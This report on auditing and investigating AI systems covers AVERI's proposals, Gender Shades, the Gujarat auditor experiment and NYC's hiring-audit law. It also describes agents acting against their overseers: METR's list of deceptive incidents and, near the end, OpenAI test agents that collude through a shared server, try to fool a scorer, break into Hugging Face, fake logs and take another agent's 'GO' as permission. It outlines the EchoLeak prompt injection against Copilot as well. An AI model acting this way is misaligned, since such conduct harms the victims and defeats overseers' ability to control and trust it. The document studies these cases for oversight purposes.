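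The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants all frontier developers to face deeper, continuous outside scrutiny. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, launched the non-profit in January 2026 on the principle that AI companies should not "grade their own homework", Fortune (2026) reported. AVERI mainly promotes audits and develops methods for them. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that it plans some pilot audits but does not intend to become a major auditor. Its funders include a company that insures AI, which would benefit from reliable audits, though no donor provides most of its money.

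Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced developers. Their main argument is that an auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company. They describe four ways this can happen:

- the auditor examines the public chatbot, while a riskier version with wider permissions is in use inside the company;
- the company changes a filter, a tool or another setting after the audit;
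- a model that is harmless in a chat window becomes dangerous as part of a system that can take many actions in a row;
- the public product is secure, but thieves can reach the model itself through a badly protected research server.

AVERI and the Forum partly agree. Brundage and colleagues also say that audits complement internal safety work, and the Forum accepts that outsiders should choose their own methods for some tests. They disagree mainly over who decides how much to examine. If the developer decides, it can keep outsiders away from whatever is most embarrassing, or fail to think of what matters most. The Forum is right that internal teams usually know more, but that is a reason to let auditors interview them.

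Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone is ready to audit the most serious risks. Companies seldom make precise, standard claims about whether they might lose control of their models, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. A model may also do well on a safety test because it was trained to pass that test.

The dispute over Anthropic's factor of two supports this objection. METR had the company's private data, but researchers on both sides were still very uncertain what it meant. The objection is weaker for simpler questions. An auditor doesn't need a science of AI control to check whether a company ran its tests before a release or had its stolen-password filter switched on. Audits can begin with those questions while researchers work on the harder ones.

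### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of an AI product, tested software that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. The software came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its version as Face++, and the audit needed no help from these companies. Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so a program could do badly on darker-skinned people and still get a high overall score.

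Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each person's gender and skin type, ran the photographs through the three programs in 2017 and calculated the error rate for each group. The programs' error rates were between 0 and 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men and between 21 and 35 percent for darker-skinned women.

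The researchers named the companies and sent them the results. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same photographs to find out whether the companies' programs had improved. They also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and described the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
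|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved a great deal, while the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos, did about as badly as the named companies had in 2017. This is fairly good evidence that naming companies helped, but it isn't conclusive, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored a year earlier, and the researchers did not choose the companies at random. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs to expect, so they may have improved more on this test than in everyday use.

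Amazon objected, fairly, that guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising who they are. The wrongful arrests in the incident databases came from matching faces to identities, which *Gender Shades* did not test. The audit did show that companies had sold face analysis software without noticing, or without fixing, a very large gap in accuracy between groups.

The products have changed a lot since then, so the error rates in the table are not a reliable guide to any product on sale today. In June 2020, during protests in the United States over police violence, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its program. Amazon extended the suspension indefinitely in 2021. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guesses gender. The audits, the protests and campaigns by civil rights groups all contributed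 to the public debate behind these decisions.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

*Gender Shades* could use a simple measure because each answer was either right or wrong. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, addressed the much harder question of whether AI agents inside frontier companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without the company's permission. Participating companies gave METR access to models and some internal information.

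As part of this work, METR collected cases in which agents had knowingly acted against the intentions of the people using them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 of them from three sources:

- 18 came from METR's own tests of models that the companies had shared;
- 24 came from public documents, of which 21 were in Anthropic's reports on its models and three in an OpenAI blog post;
- two came from participating companies, which shared them anonymously.

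METR graded each incident on two scales. "Overreach" measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and "deception" measures what it did to hide this. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to stop or catch the agent. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, then placed each incident within its tier. Seven of the incidents involved this same model, so it graded some of its own behaviour. METR has published the grading rules and scores, so others can check for bias.

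Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it.

Some of the incidents came close to the severity that a minimal rogue deployment would require, but METR judged that agents were nowhere near able to keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down. That judgment is less reassuring about everyday use than about rogue deployments, because a company that gives an agent access to its files would want to know that agents sometimes conceal what they have done.

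The 44 incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents behave this way. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Anthropic's models dominate the public incidents partly because Anthropic published so many details. A company that disclosed nothing would have had no incidents from this source, however badly its models behaved. METR also can't rule out much worse incidents that companies kept to themselves or never noticed.

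Twenty of the list's 44 incidents came from METR's tests or directly from companies, so journalists, and the databases that rely on press reports, would have had little chance of finding them. Companies may also be more willing to share an embarrassing case with an auditor who will leave out their name, but readers then can't tell which company needs to fix the problem.

The assessment also soon became outdated. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and METR then called for independent investigations of such incidents, The Decoder reported. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second risk assessment exercise, which ran from August to October 2026.

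## When can an audit's verdict be trusted?

METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence only because METR had secured the right to disclose this. Readers of other audits may see little more than the verdict. To judge how far to trust it, they need to know whether the auditor could have found a serious problem and whether it could have reported one without serious harm to its own interests.

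### How an audit can mislead

Suppose a company that sells software for screening job applications announces that an outside audit found the software fair. The company probably chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The company may also have limited the audit to office jobs, although its largest customers hire warehouse staff. If it chose which results the auditor saw, the worst cases may have been missing.

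A verdict of "fair" might not mean much. An auditor who concludes that a company takes "reasonable steps" against bias gives a regulator nothing to enforce. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), an American non-profit, argues that an assessment against a defined standard leads more readily to action, such as requiring a repair or keeping a product off the market.

The company could also have commissioned three audits and published only the most flattering one. Or it may have updated the software since the audit.

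Auditors can depend on AI companies for access as well as money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many organisations assessing AI are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. But an auditor who takes no fee may still need the company's permission to see its models next year. In a comment under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, which studies AI risk, says that Redwood mostly avoids this problem because it depends little on official relationships with developers. Losing those relationships would disappoint Redwood without threatening its survival, but it could threaten the survival of an organisation whose main work is testing unreleased models.

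An audit can reach the wrong verdict even when the auditor and the company are honest, if the model recognises that it is being tested. A model might refuse a dangerous request that looks like a test question but help with the same request when it seems to come from a real customer. Auditors can look for this by comparing test results with records of ordinary use. The comparison helps most with common behaviour, because these records may contain few of the rare, dangerous situations that the test was meant to imitate.

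### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits the plant three times, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Originally, the plant hired and paid the auditor.

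That system had several safeguards. The regulator certified auditors and had to recertify them every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Even so, plants paid on average only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported.

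Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, entered a new system, while the others went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
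2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of doing the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the reports of both groups of auditors with independent measurements.

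Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for fine particles from their boilers, while the engineers put the figure at 59 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

The new system cut these false readings by about 80 percent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations when the researchers assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not come from finding better auditors. The regulator had certified all these firms, which suggests that certification does little good while the audited company can still choose a lenient auditor.

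About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The decrease was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

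The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The researchers think this was because of how the regulator punished violations. Plants apparently cleaned up when they expected an accurate report to bring a severe penalty. The regulator warned that it would close a plant or cut off its power in over 70 percent of cases where the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 percent of cases where it was just over the limit.

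The experiment can't show how much each part of the new system contributed, because the researchers tested all the parts together. But reported pollution rose sharply when the bonus for accuracy began, so the bonus probably helped. The researchers also warn that the effects might weaken over time, for example if the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now chooses each plant's auditor, so neither officials nor auditors have any say, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. (J-PAL is the research network to which the four economists belong, so it has an interest in presenting the reform as a success.)

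### What carries over to AI

AI auditors face almost the same conflict of interest as other auditors. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly, and they believe the conflict exists in all of these markets.

Repeat measurements would work for some AI audits. A second team could recalculate a hiring tool's results from the same records, or rerun some of the hacking tests on the same model. In Gujarat, the typical repeat visit came ten days after the audit. An AI company might have changed its model by then, so it would have to keep a copy of the version the first team tested.

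Second audits and bonuses for accuracy would work much less well where experts have no agreed way to measure something. If a second team had reviewed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and disagreed with METR, nobody could have said with confidence which team was wrong or calculated a bonus for accuracy.

Random assignment is also harder in frontier AI, because only a handful of companies develop it and few teams can audit them, whereas the experiment involved 42 auditing firms and hundreds of plants in its first year. A new auditor would need months to understand a frontier AI company. For complex settings, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. That gives the auditor time to learn the business, and the company still can't dismiss them for a bad report, but it also gives the two sides time to become friendly.

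The Gujarat regulator could also close a plant, but an accurate audit of an AI company may change little if nobody with power over the company acts on it. *Gender Shades* suggests that bad publicity is sometimes enough to make companies change, but its findings were simple and embarrassing. A 60-page report on a company's internal controls will probably worry customers much less.

### New York City's audit law for hiring software

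New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that makes hiring or promotion decisions or substantially assists with them. An employer using such software must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the software. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

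The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio:

*impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group*

If the software passes 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. The four-fifths rule treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. To reach 0.8, the software would have to pass 40 percent of women.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The employer could publish its 0.6 and keep using the software without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The law's supporters hoped that publishing results would push employers towards fairer tools and let applicants avoid the worst ones.

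The ratio is easy to check but leaves a lot out. The required audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, so it could miss software that rejects older or disabled applicants. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the software picks good employees. A program that chose people by coin toss would have an impact ratio close to 1. With few applicants, one decision can change the ratio a lot. If the software passes five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, and passing one more woman would raise it to 0.8.

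In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The law applies only to certain uses of the software, such as when the employer gives its output more weight than any other factor. Two employers could therefore use the same program and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

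Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have been reasonably fair, but employers with bad results also had a strong reason to keep them private. The maximum fine for one continuing violation was $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. A reader who took the published audits as typical could easily have overestimated how fair hiring software was.

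The employers' auditors had limited access too. Most employers rent their software from a vendor, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see how it works or what data the vendor trained it on. New York City can regulate employers within its borders but not vendors based elsewhere.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement during the law's first two years and concluded that it was "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer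 that had allegedly broken the law.

The department examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, some of which concerned the auditor's independence, the data or the method. The 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published audits, so the staff could not tell from this review how many other employers should have published one.

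The department agreed to carry out ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult technical experts and monitor whether companies renew their audits each year. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources and said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. However, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers are obeying the law when most complaints go to the wrong office.

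The two accounts of the review come from firms that may gain from stricter enforcement. DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers on AI rules, and Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells audits under Local Law 144. The accounts agree on the main findings, and both report the city's response.

The city could fix some of these problems fairly cheaply by requiring every large employer to declare which hiring software it used and file its audits in one public register. Missing audits would then be much easier to spot. A pass mark would be a bigger change. It would give the audits more force but also give employers a stronger reason to choose a lenient auditor, so the city would have to check the auditors more carefully.

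### Rules for auditors

Many proposals for better AI audits begin with accreditation, in which an official body checks that an auditor is competent and impartial. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, proposes that the EU's AI Office accredit evaluators of general-purpose AI models. A public register of accredited auditors could also list their past clients and any sanctions against them, which would help customers who have never heard of the firm behind a report.

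Some auditing firms want such rules for themselves. In September 2026, several AI companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the agreement did not define who qualifies as an auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one might hire the firm that helped design the safeguards under review.

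Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, publish their methods, disclose business relationships and have their work independently reviewed. Testing a model and examining a company's management require different skills, and Desai argues that experience in one does not qualify someone for all audit work. The auditor must also be free to report a serious flaw even when the company disputes it.

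*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by Patrick Sullivan of the auditing firm A-LIGN, makes the related argument that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The Gujarat figures support this, since plants there could buy an audit for less than the cost of doing one properly.

Both firms have a commercial interest in these rules. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, and A-LIGN offers audits against several security standards and ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, according to its company profile *Patrick Sullivan*. Strict qualifications could bring both firms customers and keep out cheaper competitors. Their arguments may still be right, but this interest is a reason to notice what they leave out. Desai's list of expectations does not include changing who chooses or pays the auditor, which was central to the Gujarat reform.

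Accreditation could also exclude useful testers if governments required it for every kind of testing. Buolamwini and Gebru needed no accreditation for *Gender Shades*, which they carried out with photographs and access to three commercial programs. A sensible rule would require accreditation for legally required audits but let anyone test a public product and publish the results.

Accredited auditors also need oversight. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies. In one year, its inspectors found deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they examined, according to a letter from Senators Warren and Whitehouse. Inspectors often choose audits that look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower, but it is still a bad result for a profession with long-established standards and a dedicated overseer.

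The four largest audit firms have done much better in recent inspections by their overseer, the PCAOB. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) asks whether the firms improved or the PCAOB became less strict under political pressure, and concludes that outsiders can only speculate because the PCAOB's internal processes are secret. An overseer of AI auditors should therefore publish enough about its inspections for others to judge them.

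### Changing who chooses and pays

With a central pool, AI companies would pay fees to a regulator or an independent fund, which would choose and pay the auditors. An auditor who reported a serious fault would lose no income from that company, because the company would have no say in the next contract.

Reformers have proposed similar arrangements for financial audits. *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the American watchdog group POGO, suggests that a regulator, a stock exchange or an insurance company could assign auditors. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has good reason to want an accurate audit, but it may not want to lose a large customer by sending a harsh auditor. A regulator has no customers to lose, though it may come under political pressure or lack the knowledge to choose auditors well.

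Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. In the meantime, they would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for easy terms. They would also impose a waiting period on people moving between AI companies and auditing firms. These measures are easier to introduce than a central pool, but Gujarat's experience with certification and time limits suggests their effect may be limited while the company still chooses the auditor.

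### Publishing results and protecting testers

A duty to publish audit results works only if outsiders know which audits were planned. Companies could register each audit before it starts, naming the auditor, the product and the questions the audit will address. If the results never appeared, or the company replaced the auditor halfway through, anyone could ask why. The register would not have to include trade secrets or security flaws.

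A company that publishes an audit with unfavorable results may give evidence to people who want to sue it. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body had offered legal protection to employers who publish audits under local laws. Such protection might persuade more employers to publish, but if it were too broad, a rejected applicant could lose the right to use the best evidence of discrimination. It might be better to protect employers only from extra penalties for disclosing a problem that they promptly fix.

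Independent testers need protection for a different reason. Someone who tries to trick a chatbot into writing malicious software may be breaking the company's terms of use, and the company can close their account or threaten to sue. A safe harbour would protect people who test in good faith and follow certain rules, which might include using only their own accounts, leaving customers' data alone and giving the company time to fix a dangerous flaw before publishing it.

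A safe harbour for researchers would protect audits in which the company neither chooses the auditor nor controls the results, but it would not give testers access to the company's private records. Rules about conduct would largely prevent criminals from gaining protection by posing as researchers, because anyone who stole customer data would lose it.

POGO suggests going further in financial auditing by paying a "Red Team" a bounty for any problems it finds. An AI regulator could do the same from a central fund. The testers would earn money for finding faults, whereas an auditor hoping for repeat business may lose money by reporting them. But the testers might exaggerate small problems to earn more, so someone independent would have to judge their claims.

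### Cost, secrecy and a shortage of auditors

Better audits cost more. Auditors in the Gujarat experiment received nearly twice what other plants paid for audits. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the whole reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mainly through lower pollution, but they described these figures as far from definitive. A comparable estimate for frontier AI isn't yet possible because nobody knows how many serious harms the audits would prevent.

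High costs could also favour large companies, because a million-dollar audit that a firm with billions in revenue can afford might force a small developer out of the market. Both Desai and Brundage's group want the amount of auditing to depend on the circumstances. That would mean a cheap check for a small company's scheduling assistant and a deep audit for a model that can find flaws in banking software.

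Companies also worry about secrecy and security. Random assignment could force them to open their systems to people they have never met, and repeat measurements would bring in a second team. A regulator could reduce the risk by choosing auditors from a panel it has vetted in advance. It could also let a company reject an auditor for a specific conflict of interest, such as work for a competitor, but not for being known as strict.

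The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of AI developers, but Bramwell's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) describes it as relying on a profession that does not yet exist. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists skills, quality and access to information among the main problems in the country's AI assurance market. Even for experienced auditors, it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what they are supposed to, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

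Demand for auditors depends partly on laws that may change. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) notes that rules such as Local Law 144 and the EU AI Act have encouraged the growth of AI auditing, while the US federal government has been looking for regulations to remove. People may hesitate to spend years training for work that a new administration could make unnecessary. Interface proposes grants, competitions and other public funding to increase the supply of auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small organisations combine their expertise, so that one team could test the model while another examined the company's security.

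Strict rules on independence could at first worsen the shortage of auditors. Many of the people who understand frontier AI well enough to audit it have worked for the companies that build it, and a long waiting period would keep them out just as demand is rising. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six large companies have promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They will have to choose from the auditors available now, so immediately disclosing who chose the auditor, who paid and what the auditor could examine would be more realistic than a full accreditation system.

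## How is an AI incident investigated?

An entry in an incident database seldom explains why something went wrong. Suppose the same model of self-driving car crashes twice, once because the car in front braked unexpectedly and once because the software misread a stop sign. A database could give both crashes the same labels, although engineers would have to fix different faults. To tell the crashes apart, investigators need the kind of access that auditors ask for, such as logs, internal documents and interviews with staff. An investigation therefore combines the two methods, because the incident gives investigators a reason to examine a particular system and the access lets them find the cause.

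*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) took the crash example from editors of the AIID. The paper proposes a way to work out the causes of incidents involving AI agents and lists the records investigators would need.

### Three kinds of cause

System factors come from how the developer built the agent, so they can affect everyone who uses it. They include the training data, the training methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the scaffolding (the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools). In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a change in the system prompt.

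Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information an agent has when someone uses it. A customer-service agent may give good advice when it can look up people's orders, but only generic advice when the order system limits its requests.

Cognitive errors are mistakes in the agent's observation, understanding, decision-making or action during a task. For example, a coding assistant adding payments to a website could overlook payment code that already exists, or fail to understand that subscribers pay every month. It could also decide to build its own card form when a safer ready-made one was available, or make a good plan and then write faulty code. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as a label for observable mistakes, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

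System and contextual factors usually lead to the cognitive error, which leads to the harm. Some factors can fit more than one category. For example, a badly chosen reward in training is part of the system, but it also defines the agent's task. Ezell and colleagues advise putting such a factor in the category that best helps people find a remedy.

### A simple case

EchoLeak, an email attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers demonstrated in 2025, is a simple case. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues found several possible causes that they could not confirm or rule out from public accounts.

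| Possible cause | Type | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The surrounding software failed to filter the email or stop the data from leaving | System | Design documents, change logs and a log of what each filter did |
| The attacker's text reached an assistant that could also read private data | Contextual | The email, and a list of what Copilot could open |
| Copilot took the hidden text for a request from the user | Cognitive | Copilot's reasoning trace |
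| Copilot recognised the text as malicious and obeyed anyway | Cognitive | Copilot's reasoning trace |

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. A trace may help investigators distinguish between the last two causes, which need different fixes. Microsoft could mark outside text more clearly if Copilot misidentified the hidden text as a request, but this would probably do little if Copilot correctly identified the text as malicious.

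Reasoning traces are imperfect evidence because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. Developers who penalise a model for writing about cheating can also teach it to cheat without mentioning it. Investigators therefore also need a record of what the agent did.

The logs that investigators need may no longer exist. In 2025, Anthropic kept most inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers arrange for no storage. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete logs for an initial period and to extend that period when an investigation looks likely. The incident reports they propose would leave out private details, which investigators could request later.

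### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was far more complicated. It began when OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, on its own models. In each task, an agent has to use a specific weakness to break into a program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

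The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. But they could install software from a shared internal server, and on July 8 an agent stuck on its task used that server to leave a message asking for help. Other agents found the message and replied. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it.

The agents did not simply hand in the flags, because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each one. Hundreds of them then looked for ways to fool the scorer, and some hoped to find clues on Hugging Face.

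On July 10 an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on its servers. They reached dozens of servers, took administrator control of parts of the company's infrastructure and copied private data and code. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

### The outside inquiry

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. METR and Redwood published the resulting study, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own account.

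The three investigators agreed on terms with OpenAI on July 29 and planned to spend two days at its offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, so they spent six days there in all. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

The terms limited the inquiry to seven questions. The investigators could ask which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh question, whether the test itself had contributed to the incident. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the evidence dated from July 7 or later.

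The investigators started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every agent that had used the message board. The final collection held about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

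To check for gaps, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small pieces missing, which reduced the share of activity they could see to a little over 90 percent.

The extra material corrected a basic mistake by the investigators, who had thought that "PHASEONE", a word used throughout the message board, meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was a name, usually of an agent that had been assigning work to hundreds of others.

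Many of the transcripts were too long for anyone to read in six days, so the investigators relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the analysis. The same model had run about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes and often accepted the attacking agents' view of events. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

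The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence, faking records of their actions in at least 96 transcripts. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests like this one. Still, an investigation that relies on logs is much weaker if the agents being investigated can edit them, so developers should store a copy where agents can't reach it.

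### What the investigators found

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of those involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent.

The investigators concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked, since they could already produce the test's answers. Many early accounts had described the break-in as an attempt to steal those answers. The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had on the first night.

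In Ezell and colleagues' terms, this was an error of understanding. The agents drew a reasonable conclusion from the published paper, but that conclusion did not apply to the version of the test they were taking.

The task was an important contextual factor. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs may be impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to start looking for a way to cheat. The agents could communicate through the shared server, and some had large enough budgets to keep working for days.

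The context also included messages from other agents. Many agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, then joined in because it might help the group. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. A few agents refused to take part.

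When agents tried to hide what they had done, they nearly always reasoned about deceiving the automatic scorer rather than people. This is only mildly reassuring, because faked records would mislead a human reader just as well.

The inquiry could not explain why the research model behaved this way. OpenAI had blocked access to the model, even for its own researchers, so the investigators could not run it in similar situations. Their terms also did not cover the model's training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, or the company's response to the incident. The investigators therefore learned a lot about context and cognitive errors but very little about system factors.

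They also could not say whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or why a large share of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped early on July 12. The agreed period ended before agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters on July 19.

### What OpenAI's report adds

OpenAI's technical report covers much of what the outside team from METR and Redwood could not. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but the outside team did not see the report before publication or check its claims.

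OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software by comparing its own results with those of a hidden original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI says agents probed their surroundings in unauthorised ways more and more often during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI had also trained its models to persist and to cooperate with other agents, which probably made it easier for them to think of using a shared server as a message board.

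OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account from the same day, admits that the systems it uses to monitor agents' reasoning were not running on this test. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the same system might do worse on a new kind of attack.

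The two inquiries also emphasise different motives. OpenAI's technical report presents the break-in mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions, while its shorter account adds that many agents carried on because of their beliefs about the scorer. The remedy depends on the motive. If agents only wanted answers, OpenAI could hide them better. If they believed they would fail however they got the flag, letting them report that a task is impossible would help more. OpenAI says it is now training models to do this.

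The most damaging part of OpenAI's account concerns how its staff responded. By late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, after a security alert, staff linked suspicious activity to ExploitGym and to a message board on the shared server, but advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the server had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The people leading the response did not understand why the message board mattered. OpenAI blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the server. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

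Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. The company concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

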